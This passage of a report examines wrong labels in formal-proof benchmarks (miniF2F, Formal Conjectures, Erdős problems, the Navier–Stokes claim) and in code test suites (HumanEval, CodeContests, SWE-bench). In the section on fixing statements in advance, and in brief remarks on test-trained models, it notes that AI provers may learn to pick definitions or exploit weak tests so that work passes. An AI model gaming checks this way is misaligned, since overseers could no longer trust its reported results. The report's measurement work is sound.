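In November 2025, Ospanov and colleagues published a hand-corrected version of miniF2F. They found that the natural-language and formal statements did not match in more than half of the 488 problems, and they changed over 300 formal statements. In some cases the error was in the natural-language statement, which, for example, left out information or gave a wrong answer.

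Sixteen of the original formal statements were unprovable. One lacked a pair of parentheses, and another used the library's power function for a cube root. In school mathematics the cube root of −8 is −2, but the library's function, which comes from a definition for complex numbers, gives 1. The problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778, given that the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3. With the library's function, some negative r also meets this condition, and r³ + 1/r³ is then negative, so it cannot equal 5778. Ospanov and colleagues formally proved this counterexample.

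They published two corrected versions. In the simplified version, the problem's wording includes the answer, and the prover has to show that it is right. In the competition version, the prover gets the problem as contestants saw it, so it may have to find the answer or choose among several options.

The revision may also contain faults. Ospanov and colleagues say they provide a formal proof for every problem, but the 2026 audit reports three counterexamples in each of the two versions. A statement cannot have both a valid proof and a counterexample, so one of these claims must be wrong unless the two teams used different copies of the files.

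Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that papers using miniF2F often don't say which version they used. A label stored under a problem's name could therefore belong to any of several different statements, so anyone who keeps labels would need to keep the exact formal text with each one.

### How corrections changed the scores

Wrong statements can lower a prover's score or raise it. To measure the first effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults from four of the benchmarks. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the original statements, which were unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The sample is tiny, but it confirms that faulty statements caused some of the recorded failures. As evidence of the second effect, the auditors found that provers scored lower on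 a corrected version of ProofNet, where people had restored conditions and goals that the original left out.

Both effects appear in miniF2F. Ospanov and colleagues sorted the faulty statements by type and tested five provers on each group before and after correction. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the test half, using the simplified version of the revision.

| Fault in the original statement | Problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
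|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |

The prover gained five problems and lost 17. Its score on the whole test half fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, and these three groups account for nearly all of the change. All five provers scored lower after the correction because far more statements had been too easy than impossible.

Both kinds of fault can go unnoticed in a benchmark score because they partly cancel. They don't cancel in the labels, where a theorem wrongly marked "false" and an answer wrongly marked "correct" are two separate errors, and each can affect the choice between two candidate truth features.

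### From a problem in words to a proof

Most benchmarks supply a formal statement that somebody else wrote. A system that labels new questions would have to write its own, so Ospanov and colleagues also tested translation and proof together. One model, an autoformaliser, translated each problem from words into Lean, and a second model tried to prove the translation. The researchers then compared each proved theorem with the original problem and gave no credit if the theorem oversimplified it.

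The best pair was the Kimina autoformaliser and Goedel-Prover-V2. The table shows this pair's results on the test half. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Version of miniF2F | Lean accepted a proof | The proof also earned credit | Accepted proofs that earned no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% | 37% |
| Revised, simplified version | 74.2% | 69.7% | 6% |
| Revised, competition version | 65.6% | 61.5% | 6% |

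The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 40% to 70%, but those figures match results from different provers. For the same pair of models, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 69.7%, while the share of problems for which Lean accepted a proof fell. By that share alone, the revision would seem to have made the system worse.

Part of the rise comes from changing the questions, because the simplified version includes answers that contestants had to find. The pair still earned credit on 61.5% of the problems in the competition version, which doesn't include those answers. Human experts chose the first translation that compiled and was faithful to the words, so a fully automatic system would probably do worse. Because these experts rejected unfaithful translations, most of the 37% in the first row was probably due to miniF2F's own wording, which often differed from the competition problem.

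Replacing the experts with a language model would be risky. A model that judged the output of another autoformaliser, Herald, approved a translation for 97.5% of the original test problems, while the experts approved 62.7%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the experts checked only the first translation that compiled out of up to 128 attempts. When each system got a single attempt, the model approved 49.6% of Herald's translations and the experts approved 55.3%. More attempts give a translator more chances to produce a version that the judge wrongly approves, which would explain why the model approved more than the experts in one test and less in the other.

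The 37% is a rate of undeserved credit, not of wrong truth labels. Competition problems come with correct answers, so a proof of a simplified problem usually gives the label "true" to a claim that is true. When nobody knows the answer to a question, the submitted answer may be wrong, and a formal statement that leaves out the difficult part could allow it to be labeled "true". The benchmarks show how often statements are too weak to rule out a wrong answer, but not how often a wrong answer would be labeled "true" as a result.

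Misformalised statements have one advantage over kernel bugs as a source of wrong labels. A person can check a translation by understanding the question, without knowing the answer. Experts could therefore vet the statements even for questions that no human can solve, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis. The work is slow, so a set of labels would have to be small enough for somebody to read every statement. If only a few disagreement questions decide between two candidate truth features, the statements of those questions are the ones to read first.

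## Wrong formal statements of open problems

Problems in miniF2F and similar benchmarks have known solutions, and formalising a known solution is a good way to test a formal statement. Anyone who formalised the proof about the 997 points would reach the step that needs the points to be distinct and notice that the formal statement doesn't say so. An open problem has no known proof to use as a test. Its answer is also unknown, so a disproof that exploits a translation error can look like a discovery. A prover's failure to find a proof raises no suspicion, because people have failed too.

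*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 formal statements in Lean that Google DeepMind hosts. Of these, 1,642 are open research problems, 2,923 are solved problems, and the rest are supporting results such as textbook facts. Only 42% of the solved problems have a known formal proof, so most of them also lack this check.

The maintainers and volunteers have corrected 291 misformalised statements so far. They divide the errors into three levels. In a translation error, the original text was accurate and explicit, but the Lean version departed from it. In an underspecification error, the text was accurate but left out details that specialists would take for granted. In a source error, the text did not express what its author meant.

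| Level | Type of error | Corrected cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a dropped condition or a wrong "for all" | 140 | 48% |
| Translation | Semantic: Lean's types or operations don't behave as the translator expected | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Syntactic, such as misplaced parentheses | 9 | 3% |
| Underspecified | Unstated convention | 23 | 8% |
| Source | Reporting: the problem changed as people copied it | 15 | 5% |
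| Source | Mathematical error in the original | 1 | 0.3% |

The table counts corrections, so it probably overstates the share of translation errors. A reviewer can find a translation error by comparing the Lean statement with the text, but can't find a source error that way, because the statement and the text agree.

An audit of 100 statements from an early version, drawn at random from everything except the open problems, found at least 14 that did not match their source. Four were unprovable as written, three were weaker than the intended claim, and seven had a different meaning but were at least as hard as the original. The audit is a better guide than the number 291, which does not measure how many statements are still wrong. The rate for research problems may well be higher, since 43 of the 100 were simple facts about definitions.

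### When the original wording is wrong

Half of the open problems in the collection come from the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, often had to work out the most sensible version.

Problem 978 needed more repair than that. It concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and cannot be factored. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. Take k = 5 and this polynomial:

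f(n) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) + 8

The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120. So 8, which is 2³, divides every value of f, and none of the values is 3-power-free. The answer to the literal question is therefore "no", but for a reason unrelated to the difficulty Erdős had in mind. After several attempts to formalise the problem, the wording on Bloom's site changed. It now excludes values of k that are powers of two and polynomials like this one, where the same prime power divides every value.

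The fault in Problem 728, the only mathematical error in the table, had the opposite effect. The problem is whether there are whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are each larger than some small fraction of n and a + b exceeds n by more than a chosen multiple of log n. Setting a = b = n makes the two products identical, and a + b then exceeds n by n, which is enough once n is large. The literal answer is therefore "yes". The corrected version also limits how far a + b may exceed n, which excludes this solution.

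In both cases, a label could be correct for the published wording but give no information about the problem mathematicians were trying to solve.

### What Aristotle proved about Problem 124

In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, to prove Problem 124 in Lean. Two later accounts seem to contradict each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, which they call a misformalisation. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it.

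The problem starts from a set of different number bases, all at least 3. For each base, consider the numbers that can be written with only the digits 0 and 1. In base 4, these include 1, 4, 5, 16 and 17. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of such numbers, using at most one from each base. The bases d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ have to satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

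The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. With these bases, 24 is 17 + 7, where 17 is 101 in base 4 and 7 is 10 in base 7.

Erdős asked two versions of the question. The harder one, from a 1996 paper he wrote with Burr, Graham and Li, also requires that each number end in at least k zeros in its base, for some k ≥ 1, and that the bases have no common factor. Erdős asked the question without these requirements in two problem collections from 1997.

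The 1997 version has a short proof. It starts from a list of the powers of all the bases in order of size, with repeats. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. If the terms so far can make every number up to their sum S, and the next term x is at most S + 1, then adding x extends the range to S + x without leaving a gap. So it is enough to show that the terms smaller than x add up to at least x − 1. For a single base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because of the condition on the bases. Every positive whole number is therefore a sum of the required kind.

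The argument fails for the 1996 version because the list no longer contains 1. With k = 1, the list for the same bases begins 3, 4, 7, 9, which leaves gaps at 1, 2, 5 and 6. The hard part is showing that the gaps eventually stop.

The two accounts of Aristotle's proof therefore concern different faults. The extra hypothesis was a slip in the Lean statement and could have weakened the result, but the short proof above doesn't need it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the current entry in the collection, states the 1997 version with only the conditions given here, credits its solution to Alexeev and Aristotle, and lists the 1996 version separately as a conjecture.

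The audit is right that Aristotle proved the weaker of two versions, but wrong that the weakness came from the translation into Lean, because Erdős had asked that version himself. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom called the result a correct proof of a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. He thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswritten it, but described this as "pure speculation". He also pointed out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

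Someone who recorded "Problem 124: true" that day would have had a correct label for the 1997 question but no evidence about the 1996 one. Kevin Buzzard had asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy", and Bloom explained the difference between the two questions on the forum about three hours after the thread began.

### Small theorems that test a definition

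A formal statement can look right and still depend on a wrong definition. One file in the collection defined polynomials with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for each power of x, and the coefficients beyond its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem that assumed it would have been vacuously true. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

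A small test theorem could have exposed this immediately, because an attempt to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have failed. The maintainers encourage contributors to supply such theorems with each new definition. The collection has 2,144 of them and 608 basic results about definitions. A test theorem doesn't test anything until someone proves it, and 98% of both kinds have proofs.

Solved cases of an open problem serve the same purpose. The Hadamard conjecture is that, for every positive integer k, there is a 4k × 4k grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal. Mathematicians know that such grids exist for every k up to 166, but not whether one exists for k = 167. If a prover disproved one of the known cases, the formal definition would have to be wrong.

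Test theorems can't detect a mistake in how a statement uses its definitions. A translator who has defined points and midpoints correctly can still forget to require that the points be distinct. Misrepresentations, the largest group in the table, include many mistakes of this kind. Like program tests, test theorems cover only the cases somebody thought of. They don't help with Problem 728, where every definition was correct but the question was wrong.

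### Trying to prove and disprove every statement

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, regularly tries to prove and to disprove the statements in the collection. *Formal Conjectures* reports that manual inspection of AlphaProof's successes mainly reveals misformalised statements.

AlphaProof found a trivial solution to an early draft of Problem 918, which is about colouring the points of an infinite graph so that connected points get different colours. The draft asked for a very large graph in which every subgraph of a certain smaller size needs exactly a countable infinity of colours. One of the two original papers says "at most" that many colours, and the other leaves this out. Aristotle has found similar faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that the formal statement of Problem 56 lacked a condition, and that the one for Problem 480 required m, rather than n, to be nonzero.

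This method can detect errors at all three levels, because it doesn't require knowing what the problem was supposed to say. But it detects only errors that make a statement easy to prove or disprove. Half of the 14 faulty statements in the audit were at least as hard as the originals, so a prover would be no more likely to succeed on them. AlphaProof attempted all 100 audited statements ten times at each of two search budgets and disproved none, although four were unprovable as written.

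As with the bugs in Rocq, a few faulty statements can account for many of a prover's labels if it settles few correctly formalized problems. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong and that the prover settles 20 of those because the errors make them easy. If it also settles 10 of the 950 correct statements, two-thirds of its 30 labels come from wrong statements.

The proportion should improve as provers get better at real problems. The maintainers' first runs on a random set of 100 open problems, with modest budgets, solved none. Since then, 13 have received formal proofs, another follows from a related result, and three turned out to have been solved already in the literature. A quick proof of an open problem is therefore weaker evidence of a faulty statement than it used to be, but people still have to inspect each one, as the maintainers do for every claimed result on an open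 conjecture.

### Fixing the statement in advance

If a formal statement is published with its proof, whoever wrote the proof may have chosen definitions that made it easier. A prover trained to get proofs accepted could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Publishing the formal statement first prevents this. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, does so for 68 open problems that Bloom selected. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them.

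Questions that ask for a number or a formula need extra care. For example, a translator might leave a blank for the answer to 1/2 · 2. Lean would accept 0 as a natural number or 1 as a fraction, because the type of the answer would determine which kind of division Lean used. The maintainers now declare the type beforehand, but Lean still doesn't check whether an answer is informative. A prover asked for the smallest number with some property could reply with "the smallest number with that property". Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because the prover has to prove either the statement or its negation.

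The most prominent use of a statement fixed in advance is in the Navier–Stokes claim of September 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for any of four results, labelled A to D in its official description. In A and B, smooth fluid flows stay smooth forever. In C and D, they can break down, and an outside force may act on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can occur, along with a Lean version. The accompanying code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, covers both C, where the fluid fills all of space, and D, where the flow repeats periodically.

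According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI's Lean statement comes from the collection, with changes only to technical matters such as imports and notation. A reader can therefore check whether the theorem is the right one by comparing a short public text with Clay's description, without studying the proof. Earlier statements from the collection also helped confirm two other results announced in 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem.

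By late November, the claim had strong support but not final acceptance. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians before Clay considers it. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

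In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to understand the argument, but it matters less for a label, which depends only on the formal statement and the Lean proof.

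However, a label would have to specify whether an outside force is allowed. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published a paper that claims a breakdown without one. This is a stronger claim, and one step depends on a file of numerical data that they had still not released on 25 November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. So "can a smooth flow break down?" had a well-supported answer if a force may act on the fluid, but no trusted label otherwise. Clay's own text allows the force, so the objection that the forced version misses the point applies to Clay's text rather than to its formal translation.

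Publishing a statement early prevents people from tailoring it to a proof, but doesn't make it correct. Many of the 291 corrections were to statements already public. The maintainers also publish frozen versions of the collection so that scores stay comparable. They never correct these versions, and repairs go into the next one. A label based on a frozen version can therefore depend on a statement already known to be wrong.

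For some problems, nobody has a finished statement to publish. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, another set of formal statements, marks its version of the Yang–Mills problem, about the equations behind particle physics, as incomplete and "not a valid target". In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first half of that problem. The formal statement came with the proof, so five physicists convened by the company had to judge afterwards whether the Lean code matched the question. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, and they may well be right.

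The obstacle to stating an open problem formally is often that Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions. More than half of the statements in Google DeepMind's collection come from number theory and combinatorics, where many problems need only simple definitions. Anyone who used only statements fixed in advance would get most of their labels from these two fields.

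## Programming-contest tests that accept wrong programs

Labels for programs don't depend on what Lean's library contains. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than 100,000 programming problems have a published statement and correct solution. Many come from contests, where organisers run submitted programs on hidden tests. The organisers rarely publish those tests, so researchers who want to label a model's programs usually have to generate their own.

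### How a wrong program passes

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a wrong program that passes every test for its task in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. The task is to return the numbers that two lists share, in increasing order and without repeats. ChatGPT's program found the shared numbers, sorted them, then converted the result to a set and back to a list. A Python set has no guaranteed order, so the last step can undo the sorting.

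| First list | Second list | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The first three rows are HumanEval tests, which the program passes. The fourth is an input that Liu and colleagues generated. Python keeps a small set in eight slots, places each whole number according to its remainder after division by 8, and reads the slots in order. So 1 and 6 go into slots 1 and 6, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first. Numbers from 0 to 7 always come out in increasing order, so the program would pass every test that used only those numbers.

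Contests also reject programs that are too slow, and random tests often miss slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which a program must add up the distances from every node in a tree to the root. A naive program follows each path to the root separately. A random tree with 100,000 nodes is only a few dozen levels deep, so this takes at most a few million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it takes about five billion.

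A program that gives the right output for every input but runs too slowly is wrong under contest rules, and correct if the label covers only the output. Published error rates differ greatly depending on the definition.

### The AlphaCode audit

DeepMind's AlphaCode entered programming contests by generating a huge number of programs for each problem and submitting a few. Its developers needed reliable tests to measure progress, but the contest platform Codeforces does not show tests longer than about 400 characters in full. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) therefore checked by hand how reliable the available tests were.

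APPS is an older collection of 10,000 problems, and they built CodeContests themselves. From each dataset, they randomly picked 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved, and read one accepted program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | Not measured |
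| CodeContests, before improvements | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% |

Li and colleagues call the third column a false positive rate, a term that usually means the false accept rate. They measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which can differ greatly from the false accept rate. Suppose a model writes a million programs for a problem, 100 of them right, and the tests accept one wrong program in 10,000. About 100 wrong programs pass, so half of the accepted programs are wrong although the false accept rate is 0.01%. The false accept rates in the audit were probably low too, since Li and colleagues report that the few example tests printed with each problem eliminated about 99% of AlphaCode's programs.

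The share that Li and colleagues measured applies only to that model and that number of attempts. They drew 200 programs per problem for HumanEval, 10,000 for APPS and a million for CodeContests. More attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass, so the comparison was, if anything, biased against CodeContests.

The fall from 62% to 4% came from both adding tests and removing badly tested problems. Li and colleagues made new inputs by altering existing ones, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping characters in a text. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They then dropped problems from the validation and test sets that still had too few tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output, since a program that always printed "YES" could pass tests of that second kind.

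The 4% is two programs out of 50, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. It was measured on the validation problems, which have an average of 190 generated tests each, compared with 79 for the 13,328 training problems. He et al. cite the 46% as the share of accepted programs that are correct but too slow. That figure includes the 4% that are wrong, so the share that are correct but too slow is 42%.

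### Eighty times as many tests for HumanEval

Liu and colleagues used a tool called EvalPlus to increase the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764. Given a correct solution to each task, ChatGPT wrote about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made about a thousand more by altering these according to their type, for instance by repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus generated the expected outputs by running the reference solution, which the benchmark treats as correct.

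The table shows how many of the 164 tasks each of four models solved with one program per task. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also passed the extra tests | Wrong among those first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 6% |

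If the extra tests reject only wrong programs, the figures in the last column are minimums, because some wrong programs may have passed those tests too. The errors also changed the ranking. ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beat Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests, but came last of the four on the enlarged set. Across all 26 models, scores fell by up to 19.3% with one attempt and up to 28.9% when success on any of 100 attempts counted. These are relative falls, so a drop from 50% to 40% would count as 20%.

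Most of the 764 tests were redundant. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests and 76.2% on the full set. About 11 tests per task, selected to exercise every branch of the reference solution, lowered its score only to 86.0%. About 14 tests per task, selected because they had caught wrong programs by other models, lowered it to 78.7%. Selecting tests by the mistakes they had caught therefore exposed more of GPT-4's wrong programs than selecting them by branch coverage.

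Liu and colleagues also found that 18 of the reference solutions, or 11%, were faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it apply the 30-day limit to every month, so it rejected 31 December 1999.

None of the original tests exposed this fault, so it did not cause them to reject correct programs. If Liu and colleagues had generated new tests from the faulty solution, a test with that date would have had "invalid" as its expected answer and rejected every correct program. They avoided this by rewriting and testing all the reference solutions first. Adding tests reduces false accepts, but it can increase false rejects when the expected outputs are unreliable.

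### Scoring a test suite

Both kinds of error are easy to measure with a large collection of reliably labeled programs. Contest platforms have such collections because they record whether each submission passed the official tests. *AetherCode* (2025) and similar projects treat a test suite as a classifier and report its true positive rate (1 minus the false reject rate) and true negative rate (1 minus the false accept rate).

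Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University scored the CodeContests tests in this way. They used up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions for each of 10,166 problems, about 1.72 million submissions in all. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. The 2022 audit examined only accepted programs, so it could not have revealed that the tests were rejecting correct ones.

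### Why correct programs fail generated tests

Wang and colleagues trace these false rejects to two main causes: invalid inputs and problems that have more than one correct output. Both can arise in a simple scheduling problem, where the input is a list of tasks and rules about which tasks must come before others, and the program has to print an order that follows the rules.

A problem may guarantee that a valid ordering exists, but a randomly altered test may require both A before B and B before A. A correct program can print nonsense, crash or run forever on this input because its author relied on the guarantee. The "expected" output is only what some other program printed. Wang and colleagues wrote checks for each problem's input rules and found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests satisfied them. Requiring 30 correct programs to agree does not fully protect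 against invalid tests, since all 30 may handle a forbidden input the same way while another correct program fails on it.

The second cause is that a valid input can have more than one correct output. If a program must put tasks A, B and C in order and the only rule is that A comes before C, then ABC, ACB and BAC are all correct. A dataset that stores only ABC and compares outputs as text will reject a program that prints either of the other two. Wang and colleagues report that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces have more than one correct output, and He and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems in their own collection needed something better than a text comparison.

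The usual remedy for both is to have a language model write two small programs for each problem. A validator checks whether an input obeys the rules, and a judging program checks whether an output is correct, for instance by confirming that it lists each task after the ones it depends on. But a validator that omits a rule lets invalid inputs through, and Wang and colleagues have no automatic way to detect this. They also observe that faulty judging programs mostly reject correct answers. People make such mistakes too, and one problem in the 2007 world finals of the main university contest had an invalid test.

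Some outputs are hard to judge. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, mention problems where checking an answer means deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which is itself difficult. They needed human experts for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly the hardest problems. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) avoids the difficulty by leaving out every problem that needs a special judging program. That prevents false rejects of this kind, but it would exclude about a quarter of the questions on Codeforces.

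### Stronger tests and their error rates

Newer projects mostly have a language model write a generator, a program that produces inputs, because a model cannot print a network of a million nodes directly. *AutoCode* (2025) uses every possible small input, large random inputs, and inputs designed to make slow programs exceed the time limit. In work by He and colleagues, a model also comes up with several flawed solutions, then writes generators for inputs on which those would fail. Their expected outputs come from up to eight correct programs written by people, two of which must agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

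They compared the resulting dataset, HardTests, with CodeContests and TACO, whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. The programs came from language models and human contestants. The official verdict counted as the truth, so programs that were too slow counted as wrong. The table averages results over four difficulty levels, because labels are less reliable on harder problems.

| Programs written by | Error | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
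|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Wrong among accepted | 39% | 48% | 21% |
| | False reject rate | 21% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | Wrong among accepted | 12% | 15% | 7% |
| | False reject rate | 25% | 11% | 4% |
| People | Wrong among accepted | 19% | 22% | 21% |
| | False reject rate | 19% | 14% | 7% |

For about half of the problems given to the models, He and colleagues had to rebuild the CodeContests tests from the published description, so those columns only approximately measure the quality of the original tests. The 48% is much higher than the 4% in the 2022 audit but close to the audit's 46% figure, which also counted slow programs.

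HardTests reduced false rejects for all three groups. It also made "correct" labels on the models' programs much more reliable, but its "correct" labels on human programs were no more reliable than TACO's. He et al. attribute this difference to slow programs, which the large inputs in HardTests are good at catching. Slow programs made up 30% of the models' wrong programs and 15% of people's. A comparison of the different kinds of input supports this explanation. With only the small inputs that a model wrote directly, 58% of the accepted programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were wrong. Adding inputs from random generators lowered this to 35%, and adding inputs aimed at flawed solutions lowered it to 21%. The false reject rate rose by less than one percentage point.

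Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, use the labelled submissions to improve the tests as well as to score them. They run each draft of a test suite on programs known to be correct or wrong, show a language model which ones the tests misclassified, and have the model revise the test generator. Even with this feedback, the final tests accepted 9.1% of the wrong programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones, in an evaluation on about 11 million programs with an average of 40 tests per problem.

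The rates could be worse for new programs, because Cai and colleagues scored the tests on a pool that included the programs used to revise them. The same caution applies to *AetherCode*, whose tests accept every correct submission its developers collected and reject every wrong one. A language model may make different mistakes from the contestants who wrote those submissions, especially if its training rewards it for passing tests.

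### Tests aimed at one program

Shi and colleagues write tests for individual programs instead of one suite for all of them. They started from about 6,000 cases where the CodeContests+ tests and the official verdict disagreed, and they target programs that passed the tests but were officially rejected. A language model analyzes such a program, identifies a possible weakness, tests it on a small input and writes a generator for an input that makes the program fail.

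Random tests would miss some of the weaknesses, almost no matter how many were run. For example, a program may compare long texts by comparing short numerical fingerprints of them, which fails only if two different texts have the same fingerprint. The system can construct such a pair. Experts examined 600 of the generated inputs and found that all were valid and made the target program fail.

This approach suits the choice between truth features, because only a few programs need labels and each can get its own tests. But an attack counts only if a known correct solution passes the same test. Nearly all of these methods need such a solution, so their error rates come from problems that people have already solved. He and colleagues offer only an initial idea for making tests without a known solution. The official verdicts also come from finite test suites, so all of these figures count a program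 as correct if the contest organisers missed its fault.

A formally verified program can replace the trusted solution. *VeriContest* (2026) takes its expected outputs from programs proved to meet a formal specification, which rules out faults like the missing brackets in HumanEval. A proof does not catch errors in the specification itself, so *VeriContest* also pairs valid inputs with deliberately wrong outputs and revises any specification that accepts a wrong output. In one problem, a program must report the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the answer −9 and −8.

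## SWE-bench: tests that accept wrong fixes and reject right ones

A contest problem specifies its inputs and outputs exactly, but most programming work starts from something vaguer, such as a user's complaint that a library crashes. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turns such complaints into tasks and uses tests written by the programmers who resolved them.

Users of open-source projects report bugs in posts called issues in the project's public code repository. A programmer who fixes one submits a pull request, which contains the change to the code (the patch) and often new or edited tests. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, explains how SWE-bench's creators built tasks from these records. They collected pull requests that the projects had accepted, kept those that addressed a reported issue and changed the tests, and ran the tests to confirm that they failed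 before the patch and passed after it. This gave 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects.

A model receives the issue and the code from before the human fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The benchmark's software then runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second set passed both before and after, and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

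The programmer wrote the new tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may miss mistakes that the programmer did not make, and they may require details that only that fix has.

OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. It had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, each with human-written requirements. Like most contest tests, these tasks depend on a known solution. Several teams have looked for wrong labels by comparing models' patches with the human fixes.

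### Accepted patches that behave wrongly

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three AI systems had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed its tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed, so the researchers first ran all of each project's test files. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passes, not counting tests of coding conventions, such as checks for stray spaces.

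They then built a tool called PatchDiff, in which a language model compares the two patches and writes a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference is not necessarily a fault, so they studied 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51.

If the rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260 patches, about 74 of them are wrong. The full test files also caught 23 wrong patches that PatchDiff missed, which brings the estimated total to 97, or about 11% of the accepted patches. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

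One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates because SymPy's check for imaginary numbers was faulty. The human fix corrected the check, while the model's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. With the model's patch, ordinary points worked, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject.

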